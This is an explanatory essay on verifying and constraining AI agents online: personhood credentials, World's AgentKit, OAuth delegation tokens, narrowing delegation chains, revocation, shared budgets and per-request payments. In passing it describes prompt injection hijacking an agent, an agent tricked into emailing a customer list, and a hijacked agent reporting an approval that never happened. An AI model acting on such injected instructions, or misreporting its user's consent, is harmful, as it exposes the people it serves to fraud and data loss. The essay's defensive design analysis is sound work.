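A shared code also exposes agents that pretend to be unrelated. A buyer might send several agents to make low offers for a painting, so that the seller loses confidence in the price and accepts a slightly better offer from the same buyer. A seller can have agents bid against a real customer to push the price up. In both cases the auction site would see that several supposedly independent bidders share one code.

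According to the paper, most honest principals would join even if verification were voluntary. This prediction is based on economic models of disclosure, in which people with good news that others can check reveal it, so silence starts to look like bad news. People with the next-best news then have a reason to reveal theirs, and this continues until only those with something to hide stay silent. Likewise, agents without proof would come to look suspect.

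But this works only if honest people can easily get the proof. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a marketplace, 900 acting for honest people and 100 for dishonest people, and none of the dishonest group offers proof. If 95 per cent of the honest group offers proof, the agents without it are 45 from the honest group and 100 from the dishonest group. Suspicion is then reasonable, because 69 per cent of the agents without proof act for dishonest people. If only 1 per cent of the honest group has proof, 891 of its agents lack it, along with the same 100 from the dishonest group. Only about 10 per cent of the agents without proof then act for dishonest people, almost the same share as among all the agents, so a marketplace that distrusted them would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

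The 1 per cent case is closer to present conditions. World says it has verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries, SecurityBrief US reported, or about one person in 450 worldwide. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) notes that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. Other issuers would add to the total, but for now one can infer very little about an agent from its lack of a credential. Adler and colleagues themselves warn that others may discount what people say if those people choose not to verify.

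### World's AgentKit

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the company-backed project that has gone furthest in applying this idea to agents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded World, which built its identity system by offering cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their irises (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). The scanner, called the Orb, checks that each person is new to the system.

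In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, a set of tools that lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents. World calls an agent with a delegated ID a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Snow remarked that a company founded to protect people from bots was now helping bots borrow a person's humanity. Someone who wants to count people would see no contradiction, since they want each bot to count towards its owner's limit.

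An agent in this system needs a crypto wallet, which here serves mainly as a key for signing messages. The owner enters the wallet's address in a small program that opens a World ID check. According to Worldcoin's instructions, the system then links the wallet to an anonymous identifier for the owner in AgentBook, a registry on a blockchain (a shared public database). The owner has to do this only once per wallet.

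Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes the next steps at Exa, which sells web searches to software. When an agent without an Exa account requests a search, Exa tells the agent to pay and includes a challenge, which the agent signs with its wallet. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and receives the anonymous identifier, known as a humanId. It then checks how many free requests that human has left this month.

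Each person gets 100 free searches and 100 free retrievals of page contents, shared among all of that person's agents. World says a free-trial limit applies "per human, not per agent". Marta's 40 agents would average two and a half free searches each. After that they would pay through x402, a system for automatic payments by software. A service can also give human-backed agents unlimited free access or a discount.

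Exa learns that a registered wallet signed the request and which humanId it belongs to, but not who the person is. However, the humanId seems less private than the pseudonyms that Adler and colleagues require, because Exa gets it from a registry that every other service can also consult. One developer project on GitHub lets two agents with different wallets recognise that they have the same owner by comparing their humanIds. Two services could presumably compare their records in the same way and find that they had served the same person. World ID's nullifiers differ from one service to another, but a service that looks people up in AgentBook doesn't get that benefit.

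World later opened AgentKit to users of common coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. Users link a verified World ID to an agent through an interface called ToolRouter, as Unchained reported.

A research engineer at the World Foundation said that Moltbook had directly influenced the design. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer named two problems on Moltbook: humans who pretended to be bots and people who ran large networks of bots. AgentKit would help with the bot networks, since Moltbook could have counted owners as well as agents. It wouldn't do much about humans pretending to be bots, because a person with a registered wallet can write a post by hand and sign it as an agent, and the signature will be just as valid.

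### What a valid proof leaves open

Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, tells its customers that AgentKit proves a real human is behind an agent. That claim is slightly too strong. The check shows that a verified human once registered the wallet and that something with access to the wallet signed this request. The agent signs by itself, so Marta may not know what it is requesting, and nothing in the exchange shows that she approved it. The proof looks the same if she lends or sells the wallet.

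Approval requires a separate step, which some developers are trying to add. ClawHub's *World AgentKit-backed HITL approvals for OpenClaw protected tools* is a volunteer's add-on, still in testing, that blocks chosen tools until a human approves their use. The identity company Okta plans a product to verify the human behind an agent and its actions, but SecurityBrief US noted that it was at an early stage and that Okta had not committed to delivering it. If people had to confirm every action, they would lose much of the time that agents save them.

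The gap matters most where a single action can do serious damage. On 19 October 2026, World announced a package for banks at the Money20/20 conference in Las Vegas. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reports that it combines the World ID app, a check for people on Zoom calls, and AgentKit. World says the package will help banks trust transactions, customer requests and video calls, including those that involve agents.

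A bank has less use for an anonymous count than a concert venue does, because it already has to know its customers by name. When an agent asks it to move £5,000 out of Marta's account, the bank needs to know that the agent works for Marta and that she agreed to this payment. A proof that the agent works for some unique human establishes neither. The bank could link her humanId to her account in advance to confirm that the agent works for her. The Zoom check may be the more useful part of the package for confirming that she agreed to the payment, since it checks a person who is on the call at that moment.

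If Marta's city accepts one comment per person in its public consultation on the bus lane, a credential stops her agents from filing 40. As with the book reviews, though, counting people accurately doesn't show whether each comment expresses its sender's own opinion. That is a smaller problem than the one the United States faced in 2017, when bots submitted nearly 18 million comments on internet regulation. Adler and colleagues offer the credential mainly as a remedy for fraud on that scale.

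They acknowledge that it can't stop a holder from verifying a single account on a dating site and then having an AI agent use the account to run a romance scam. They reply that one false profile will catch fewer victims than a hundred, and that the site can ban the holder for good once somebody complains. Both points are fair, although an agent with one profile can talk to far more people at once than a human swindler can.

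A dating site might want to go further and forbid verified members from delegating any conversations to agents. Adler and colleagues concede that the site would have trouble detecting violations, because the agent takes over after the person has signed up. They suggest looking for signs of automation, such as round-the-clock activity. The site would then have to detect software again, which counting people was supposed to make unnecessary.

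## The case for naming the agent and its principal

The dating site has to look for signs of software because agents that use a member's log-in don't identify themselves. Supporters of explicit delegation want agents to tell every service they contact that they are software, whom they are acting for, and what that person has allowed them to do. Marta's bank needed to know this about her agent before moving the £5,000.

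In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) call this authenticated delegation and build it from log-in technology that much of the web already uses. Of the four claims a check may establish, their design aims to prove identity and authority, but not presence. The agent discloses that there may be no human present, and the service relies on a record of what the human permitted beforehand.

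### Acting as Marta and acting for Marta

Today an agent often impersonates its user. It uses Marta's password, or a browser where she is already logged in, and the service treats it as Marta. Services often record an agent's requests exactly as if the user had made them, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used log-in standard.

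This is bad for Marta too. A password lets an agent do everything she can do on the site. If one of her 40 agents starts ordering the wrong books, she can stop it by changing the password, but that also locks out the other 39.

Under delegation, the agent has its own credential, which refers to Marta's permission. People already do this with ordinary software. When a calendar service needs to read someone's flight bookings, it sends them to the airline's site to log in and approve. The airline then gives the service an access token, a piece of data that gives access only to the bookings. The service never receives the password. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind this exchange, also lets access continue while the user is offline, which suits agents that work overnight.

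Services benefit from knowing what an agent can't do as well as whose it is. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it everything a doctor would get, including a specialist's video assessment that it can't process. The agent makes a recommendation from the text alone and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. Nobody acted dishonestly, and a check on the doctor's identity would have passed, but if the agent's credential had listed its limits, the portal could have asked a human to watch the video.

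### Three tokens

OpenID Connect is an addition to OAuth that lets a website learn who has logged in through another company, as with a "Sign in with Google" button. It already has a token that identifies the user. South and colleagues add one for the agent and one for the permission. Marta would use them like this:

1. She logs in to her OpenID provider, the company that vouches for her log-ins. It signs a user ID token, the same kind that people use for everyday sign-ins.
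2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the AI company does it for her when she creates the agent. The resulting agent-ID token contains a unique identifier. It can also describe the agent's abilities, its limitations and its links to other systems.
3. She signs a delegation token, which contains a hash of each of the other two tokens. Nobody can then attach her permission to a different agent. The token also lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has revoked it.
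4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks the signatures, the hashes, the expiry time and the permissions before it grants access.

South and colleagues distinguish an agent's tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from the resources it uses, such as a folder or a database. Because tasks are difficult to define exactly, they recommend strict rules about resources. Marta could write in plain English that her agent may use the stock list but not the accounts, have an AI model turn this into formal rules, and check the result. Any service that enforces those rules is protected even if somebody deceives the agent. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions to the agent, an attack called prompt injection, but the agent still couldn't open a folder that the rules don't allow it to use.

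Marta may not read the rules carefully. If each of her 40 agents asked for approval five times a day, she would get 200 requests a day and would probably start approving them without reading them. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends setting general policies, such as a budget, and asking the user only when an action is risky or unusual.

The design also poses a privacy risk, because an OpenID provider takes part in every log-in and could record all the services that Marta's agents visit. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can show to a service without involving the issuer. These reveal less, but OpenID Connect has more mature software for renewing and revoking tokens. Users would also have to authorise their agents separately at each service, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email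 program and logging in to one account after another.

### Buying twenty travel guides

Suppose Marta wants an agent to restock her shop's travel section. She allows it to order books from one wholesaler, up to a total of £300, until six o'clock on Friday evening. The agent exchanges this permission for an access token from a server that the wholesaler trusts. In simplified form, the token looks like this:

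```
{
  "iss":   "wholesaler-login",
  "aud":   "wholesaler-orders",
  "sub":   "marta-4471",
  "act":   { "sub": "buying-agent-07" },
  "scope": "order:books",
  "limit": "GBP 300",
  "exp":   "Friday 18:00"
}
```

The subject field, `sub`, contains Marta's customer number, and the actor field, `act`, contains the agent's identifier. If the agent had logged in with her password, the token would have had a subject but no actor. The other fields give the issuing server, the service that should accept the token, the permitted actions, the spending limit and the expiry time. A real token would store the time as a number, and the two sides would have to agree on a format for the spending limit.

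On Tuesday the agent orders 20 guides for £180. The wholesaler checks the server's signature, the time, the scope and the amount, and records that buying-agent-07 placed the order for Marta. The agent can't add a box of till rolls, because the scope covers only books. On Thursday it tries to spend another £150 on guides, and the wholesaler refuses because only £120 of the limit is left.

This is the on-behalf-of flow that South recommends in place of impersonation. Proposals differ on where to put the agent's name. South mentions `act` and another field, `azp`. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) uses the `client_id` field. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A wholesaler that wanted to treat agents differently from people would have to know which field to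 check.

If the agent finds a collection of atlases for £900, the server can refuse the purchase or send a request to Marta's phone. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the server obtain the approval and issue a new authorisation, rather than rely on a click in the agent's own window. This makes sense, because a faulty or hijacked agent could report a click that never happened. The same draft forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, since an attacker might get the model to reveal them. If the server sends a phone request for the atlases but not for the guides, Marta has to be present only for the expensive purchase.

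### Agents that hire agents

Suppose the buying agent hires two others, one that specialises in maps and one that compares delivery prices. The wholesaler then receives an order from software Marta has never heard of. The wholesaler needs evidence of the whole delegation chain, the sequence of permissions that leads from Marta to the order.

Several recent designs share a rule that authority may only shrink as it passes along the chain. If Marta grants the permission A₁ and later agents receive A₂, A₃ and so on, the last agent may do only what all the permissions allow:

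A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Marta allowed her buying agent to buy any books, up to £300, until Friday. The buying agent might let the map specialist buy only atlases, up to £80, until midnight on Wednesday. If the map specialist hires another agent and adds stationery to the list, the addition has no effect, because Marta never allowed stationery. The system *AgentCap* (2026) treats an attempt to widen authority as a malformed request.

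The rule limits the damage when an attacker takes over an agent. The delivery agent reads many outside web pages, so it is probably the most likely of the three to encounter a prompt injection. If it only has permission to look up prices, an attacker who controls it can't use it to order anything.

Recording a chain of delegation doesn't reduce the authority passed along it. In an OAuth procedure called Token Exchange, an agent swaps one token for another, and the new token can list earlier actors in its `act` field. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that these nested entries record who acted for whom, but the procedure doesn't work out and enforce a smaller permission at each step. The last agent in a fully documented chain could therefore have all of Marta's original authority.

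An agent can use Token Exchange to ask a central server for a narrower token. This keeps control in one place but adds a delay at every step. A token format called a macaroon lets an agent do the narrowing by itself. In the standard version, the issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a tag for the token, t₀ = H(K, token), where H is a keyed hash function that nobody can run backwards. To add a condition, the buying agent computes

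t₁ = H(t₀, "atlases only")

and passes on the condition and t₁ but not t₀. The map specialist can add further conditions in the same way. It can't remove this one, because it would need t₀. The issuer, which knows *K*, repeats the calculation and rejects the token if the final tags don't match.

A basic macaroon doesn't show who added each condition. If an auditor will need to know that, each agent must also sign the permission it passes on, as in *AgentCap*. The signatures in Marta's chain would then show the following.

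| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's, on Marta's ID token | Someone logged in to this account | Whether she has other accounts |
| The provider's, on the agent-ID token | The agent is on the provider's register | Whether it behaves as described |
| Marta's, on the delegation token | Someone with her signing key granted these permissions | Whether she understood them |
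| The buying agent's, on the map specialist's permission | It passed on this part of its authority | Whether it chose a suitable agent |
| The map specialist's, on the order | Software with its key sent this order | Whether Marta would have wanted it |

All this checking adds little data or delay, so speed and size clearly aren't the main obstacles to delegation chains. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a token chain for agents, reports a size of 340 to 380 bytes per delegation, so ten delegations take up less than 4 kilobytes. In a trial with several agents, the protocol caused 0.086 per cent of the total delay. It also rejected all 600 attacks, of six kinds, in its designers' tests, though these included only attacks the designers had thought of.

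The meaning of permissions is a bigger obstacle. A wholesaler can check that £80 is less than £300, but it can't tell whether another company's permission to "manage inventory" is narrower than its own permission to order books unless somebody has defined how the two compare. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that such comparisons remain specific to each field. In April, *AI Identity* (2026) found that services had no shared vocabulary for them and that no widely deployed token format contained a verifiable delegation chain. The principle itself is also less settled than the number of proposals suggests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an intuition that a few early sources share.

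### Stopping the last agent in the chain

On Wednesday afternoon Marta finds that the buying agent has been ordering books she already owns, so she revokes its permission. But the map specialist still has a token that looks valid.

If the wholesaler checks every link when an order arrives, nobody has to send a message down the chain. In *AgentCap*, the verifier starts with the last permission and works back to the original grant. At each step it checks that the permission has a valid signature, is no wider than the one it came from, and hasn't been revoked. A revoked permission invalidates everything that depends on it. The verifier can't rely on an earlier check, because Marta may have changed her mind since.

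Live checks take time, however, and depend on a server that may be out of reach, so a service may prefer a recent copy of the revocation records. Token Status List, one of the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, defines a format for publishing the status of tokens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework notifies services when someone withdraws access. South nevertheless calls revocation "largely unsolved", because agents may have narrowed a token offline and passed it on several times before its owner revokes the original.

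Delays in learning that an agent has been revoked matter more when the agent acts quickly. If a service accepts status records up to *d* minutes old, and a revoked agent acts *r* times a minute, the agent can take up to r × d further actions. An agent placing six orders a minute could place 60 more if the service accepts records ten minutes old. South suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. If the token allows only five more orders, the agent can place no more than five, however late the service learns of the revocation. Kasselman and colleagues favour tokens that expire quickly, which reduces the need to revoke them.

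Revocation is more complicated if an agent works for several people. If Marta and her business partner have both authorised the same delivery agent and she revokes her permission, the agent should stop working for her but not for him. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that treats permissions as a network and removes only the revoked link. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path to it is valid. A service would have to check which path each order relied on, or the agent could keep buying for Marta under her partner's permission.

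### What an auditor can reconstruct

Kasselman and colleagues want the record of each action to include at least the agent, the person or system it acted for, the service it used, what it asked to do and whether it received permission. They also want it to include the time, an identifier that links related requests, any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any revocation and its cause.

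With these records, an auditor could establish that Marta had allowed the buying agent to spend £300 on books, and that the buying agent had allowed the map specialist to spend £80 on atlases. The auditor could also see that the map specialist ordered £75 worth of atlases at 14:02 on Wednesday, and that Marta revoked the buying agent's permission at 14:10. The order was therefore within the agents' authority when the wholesaler accepted it.

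The auditor would still not know why the map specialist bought atlases that Marta already had. Marta may have told the buying agent to avoid duplicates, and it may have left this out when it briefed the specialist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how each agent summarises or trims the task for the next one, until the final action has a valid credential but little connection with what the user authorised. Keeping every instruction would help explain the error, but it would also mean keeping any private information in those instructions.

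Another gap is that permissions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. Marta may allow an agent to read her customer list and to send emails. Someone could then trick the agent into emailing the list to a stranger, and each request would be within its authority. *Bounded Agents* notes that ordinary OAuth permissions don't restrict combinations of actions or account for what an agent has already done.

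In DiResta's terms, a delegation token distinguishes an agent acting *as* Marta from one acting *on behalf of* her, because the agent appears under its own name. The token can't show whether the agent acted *instead of* her, because an objection to the bus lane can have a valid chain of signatures even if she has no opinion about the lane.

### A budget that agents can't spend twice

The rule that authority may only shrink doesn't limit combined spending. If the buying agent hires three specialists and gives each a limit of £300, none of them has more than Marta allowed, but together they can spend £900. The buying agent could instead give each of them £100, but then one specialist might have to pass up a £120 atlas while the others left their shares unspent. A shared counter lets any specialist use the remaining money without exceeding the total, as long as the counter checks and updates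 that total in a single step, like the concert venue's count of tickets.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes such a counter. Its writers are executives at ChainIT, an identity and payments company, and the paper sets out the design of the company's system. In their example, a finance director, Jane, lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud computing suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When $5,000 of the month's allowance is left, the agent proposes two $4,000 payments at the same time. ChainIT's ledger handles requests one at a time and reserves the money as it checks the balance, so one payment reserves $4,000 and the other fails because only $1,000 remains.

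The system also ties each authorisation to one exact payment. It computes a hash of the payer, the payee, the amount, the currency and other details. After reserving the money, it issues a credential for that hash, which works once and expires within seconds or minutes. The software that sends the payment recomputes the hash from the final instruction and stops if the two differ. If a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details after Jane has approved a payment, her approval no longer matches it. Larger payments need human approval of the exact hash. For example, Jane and a second person must both approve a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, and their approval doesn't change the agent's own limits.

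Jane's agent may not delegate to others, so the example shows one agent making parallel requests. The same method should work for Marta's three specialists if every order goes through the ledger. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help if someone deceives Jane about an invoice, or if an attacker takes over a legitimate agent that can still use its key. The attacker could spend at most what remained of the budget, and only with approved suppliers.

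### Where the standards stand

Several groups are working on parts of this. The IETF approved a working group called Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth) Group history*. The group's task is to standardise how automated visitors prove cryptographically which company or product they belong to. Many now give only a name, which any program can copy.

The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, includes AI agents that visit websites for users but explicitly excludes authenticating those users. Such a signature could show the wholesaler that a request came from a particular company's agent, but not that the agent was working for Marta. The charter also excludes tracking bots' reputations and detecting bots that don't take part.

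The group was due to complete its main specifications in April 2026. The IETF's (2026) agenda for a meeting on 22 July still listed proposals under their individual authors' names, and two of these take quite different approaches. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) would have automated visitors sign their requests so that a website can verify who they are. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) would let a website admit wanted bots and limit their requests without tying any request to a particular sender. An earlier proposal, *webbotauth usecases* (2026), reported "some disagreement about the group's scope".

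These documents are Internet-Drafts, which expire within six months and which the IETF asks people to cite only as work in progress. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, has advanced further than most. By September 2026, an IETF working group on identities for software had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover both delegation through several agents and evidence of the user's consent. A draft by Kumar (2026) covers narrowed delegation but leaves payments and budget ledgers to other specifications, so it wouldn't solve the problem of the three specialists.

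Payment companies have their own schemes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South described it in October 2025, uses signed instructions called mandates. Marta would sign an "intent mandate" for an atlas costing up to £80, and then a "cart mandate" for the particular atlas her agent found. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, as long as the atlas meets all her conditions. The seller then has evidence of both what she asked for and what the agent chose. Blackburn and colleagues note that Visa has a Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a protocol for checkout by agents. South warns that if every vendor builds its own identity system for agents, developers will have to connect to each one separately.

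The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) say in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the project will begin with agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. It won't initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. According to the programme note for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, and the project was still being planned in November.

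Neither effort fully solves the wholesaler's problem. Web Bot Auth would help the wholesaler identify the agent but not the customer. NIST's project would link agents to their users, but initially only within an organisation, and Marta's agent comes from outside.

Agents that operate a web browser can avoid these systems. South notes that such agents bypass the usual permission checks and that services can hardly distinguish them from their users. If logging in as Marta remains the easiest way to order books, her agent will probably keep doing it. Services that want agents to use delegation tokens may have to make the tokens worth using. South and colleagues suggest a separate entrance for agents, which a website could advertise in robots.txt, the file where sites leave instructions for automated visitors.

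### Ten email addresses, ten valid tokens

A delegation chain is only as informative as the identity at its start. South and colleagues would accept an email account, a stronger form of digital identity or an account within an organisation as that identity. An email account may be enough for the book wholesaler. It shows that the order comes from the same customer as last month's, and the delegation token shows that this customer authorised it.

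A concert venue that sells two tickets per person needs more than valid signatures and permissions to enforce its limit. Suppose Marta has ten email addresses and uses each to authorise a different agent to buy two tickets. All ten agents identify themselves as software, and their signatures and permissions are valid. The venue sees ten different values in the `sub` field, so it sells her 20 tickets. World's AgentKit would count all ten agents towards one person's limit, but it wouldn't show what she authorised each of them to do.

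South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with personhood credentials where a service needs both kinds of evidence. The `sub` field can contain a service-specific pseudonym instead of a name or email address. If the issuer has checked that each person gets only one pseudonym, the venue can enforce its limit and still verify the agent's authority. Without that check, a provider could derive a pseudonym from each of Marta's ten email accounts, which would hide her addresses from the venue but still leave her with ten pseudonyms.

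## The case for limiting actions instead of identities

Marta's ten email addresses get her 20 tickets because the venue counts customers, and she can become ten customers for free. If the venue charged for every request, the extra addresses would gain her nothing. In the earlier formula, T = k × r (accounts times actions per account), a price of *c* per action means that she pays

c × T = c × k × r,

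whether she uses ten accounts or one, and whether she clicks herself or sends 40 agents.

Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that bots do harm because they operate beyond human scale. On this view, a site that knows each visitor is within a limit it has set doesn't also need a name or proof that the visitor runs approved software. An agent that makes three requests puts about as much load on the site as a person who makes three. Trying to tell agents from people also harms legitimate users. People who use a VPN or a private browsing window look like bots and meet repeated CAPTCHAs, and sites that can't distinguish a customer's agent from an abusive one block both.

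The limit has to be based on something scarce, or an abuser will get more of whatever the site counts. Computing time was the first candidate.

### Postage paid in computing time

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring the sender of an email to perform a calculation first. Someone who writes a few emails a day wouldn't notice, because their computer is idle most of the time, but a spammer who sends millions wouldn't have enough computers. In the best-known version, Adam Back's hashcash, the sender's computer tries one number after another until the hash of the recipient's address, the time and that number begins with enough zeros. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, while the recipient needs only one calculation to check the answer. Because the hash includes the address and the time, a spammer can't use the same solution for a million recipients.

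Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and they assumed the spammer wanted $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email and might do so again if spam became scarcer. At that price, the spammer would reach $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day, so the puzzle must take at least 86,400 ÷ 2,000 = 43.2 seconds.

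An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. After Laurie and Clayton allowed for spammers buying fast machines, the limit was only eight times what the average sender sent. Spammers could also hijack other people's computers and use them for free. If they controlled a million machines, keeping spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took almost six minutes per email, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day.

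Many honest senders send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton looked at one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Over a whole day, the stricter limit would have stopped only 1.56 per cent of them. But the hourly figures matter more, because a spammer's machine runs all night while many people switch theirs on shortly before they write. The stricter limit, of about 11 emails an hour, would have obstructed 13 per cent of customers. The looser limit, of 83 an hour, would have obstructed 5 per cent.

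Back objected that senders could do the proof-of-work only when they first wrote to a stranger. In a mailing-list reply, *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) conceded that this might well change the calculations but said it would add lots of complications. One obvious complication is that a recipient who requires more work from strangers than from friends has to be able to recognise friends, so the scheme again depends on identity.

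### A spammer, a scalper and a fan

A price *c* deters an action only if the action is worth less than *c* to the sender. It spares honest users only if their actions are worth at least *c* to them. One price can therefore do both jobs only when

highest value of an abusive action < c ≤ lowest value of an honest one.

"Value" here means what the sender would pay, which depends on the sender's wealth as well as how much the action matters. *c* is what the sender actually gives up, which is nothing if the computer or the money is stolen.

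Suppose the concert venue charges for everything people send through its website, both messages and ticket requests. Tickets cost $50 and resell for $90, and one request in four succeeds. Three people use the site:

- A spammer sends advertisements for mortgages. Laurie and Clayton estimated that about 3 spam emails in 100,000 led to a sale, and they reported that a mortgage lead was worth $50. Each message is then worth 0.15 cents.
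- A scalper makes $40 on each ticket, so a request with a one-in-four chance is worth $10.
- A fan with a low income could stretch to $62 for a ticket, $12 more than its price. A request is worth $3 to her.

| Price per request | Spammer | Scalper | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| $5 | Stops | Continues | Gives up |
| $11 | Stops | Stops | Gives up |

A one-cent charge works very well against the spammer because it is nearly seven times what a message earns, and the fan will hardly notice it. But no charge removes the scalper and keeps the fan, because the scalper gives up only above $10 and the fan gives up above $3. At $10 per request, the four requests that an average ticket takes add $40, bringing the ticket's total cost to $90. The venue then collects the profit the scalper would have made, and the fan still can't afford to go.

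A refundable deposit is meant to charge abusers more than honest users. The sender puts down an amount *d* and gets it back unless the action is reported as abusive. If senders lose the deposit with probability *p* for abusive actions and *q* for honest ones, the expected charges are p × d and q × d. Suppose recipients report half of all spam but only one honest message in a hundred. A $1 deposit then costs a spammer an average of 50 cents per message and an honest sender 1 cent, plus the inconvenience of having the money tied up.

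The deposit helps only if somebody can recognise abuse. Venue staff might check names at the door and keep the deposit when the ticket holder isn't the buyer, but then the venue is checking identities again. If staff catch half of the resold tickets, the deposit must exceed $80 to eliminate the scalper's $40 profit. The fan would get her deposit back, but she would need more than $130 upfront to buy a $50 ticket.

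### Agents that pay for each request

Computing time was a substitute for money because nobody had a convenient way to collect a hundredth of a cent. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out that a fixed card fee would exceed the payment. The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025, is meant to let software make payments this small.

When an agent requests a paid resource, the server replies with the price and status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved long ago but hardly anyone used. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar, and repeats the request. A company known as the facilitator then checks the authorisation, submits it to a blockchain and pays the network fee. If Marta's forum charged a tenth of a cent per post, her agents' 1,000 posts a day would cost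 her $1, or $100 at ten cents per post.

Coinbase claims more than 169 million payments by 590,000 buyers in the first year, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of the traffic, from September 2025 to June 2026 and found much less trade than this suggests. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. In 21 per cent of them, the money went back to the same wallet or round a closed loop. Another 64 per cent were between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because the same source had funded them.

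Linked wallets don't prove fraud, since a company that holds wallets for its customers' agents would leave the same trace. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine trade, from the $187,861 they could show reached a service they could name to the $20.3 million they could not prove was manufactured.

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, asked how many of the payers were agents, since an ordinary script can follow the same steps. His employer, the blockchain analytics company TRM, identified $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains. Removing self-payments and other suspicious flows left $25.6 million, of which 0.6 to 7.5 per cent, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The lower figure comes from a stricter test, which probably misses some agents because it excludes any that repeatedly buy one service at one price. More recently,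 the number of payments has grown while their size has shrunk. Cryptopolitan (2026) reported 8.7 million transfers in the week of 17 August, worth $367,950 in total, or about 4 cents each.

These figures show that software can make very small payments in enormous numbers. They provide little evidence about whether charging agents reduces abuse, because few of the payments clearly come from agents buying something from a stranger. They also show a weakness in using payment as a filter, because money deters only if it leaves the sender's control, and a seller who buys from himself gets it back. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce the count on Base for about $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. If a marketplace ranked sellers by their number of paid orders, a seller could raise his rank by paying himself, at about that fee per order.

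### One buyer with thousands of agents

World and Coinbase argue that payment can't replace proof of a unique person, because one buyer can fund thousands of agents. Whether that is a problem depends on what the service provides.

It is a serious problem for votes. At $1 a vote, someone with $5,000 to spend gets 5,000 votes. If the organisers raise the price to $100, the buyer gets only 50, but most other people stop voting, so the buyer's share of the result may go up. Petitions and public consultations have the same problem, since their totals are meaningful only if each person counts equally. So do scarce goods that a service wants to share out fairly, as the scalper and the fan show. Free trials are similar, because charging for them would defeat their purpose. Exa, for example, needs some way to count people to offer 100 free searches per person.

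The objection has little force when a service sells computing capacity at a price that covers its cost. Exa has no reason to care whether 4,000 paid searches come from 4,000 people or from Marta's 40 agents. Charging per use would also deal with Anthropic's heaviest Claude Code users without counting people. The exception is a sudden shortage, when a service can't add machines fast enough and has to ration capacity because one rich buyer could otherwise take everything that is left.

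A city's complaints office doesn't fit neatly into either group. A fee of a few dollars could pay for the staff to handle twelve times as many complaints, but the office has a duty to hear people who can't afford the fee, so it needs a limit that doesn't depend on money.

### Credentials that work a fixed number of times

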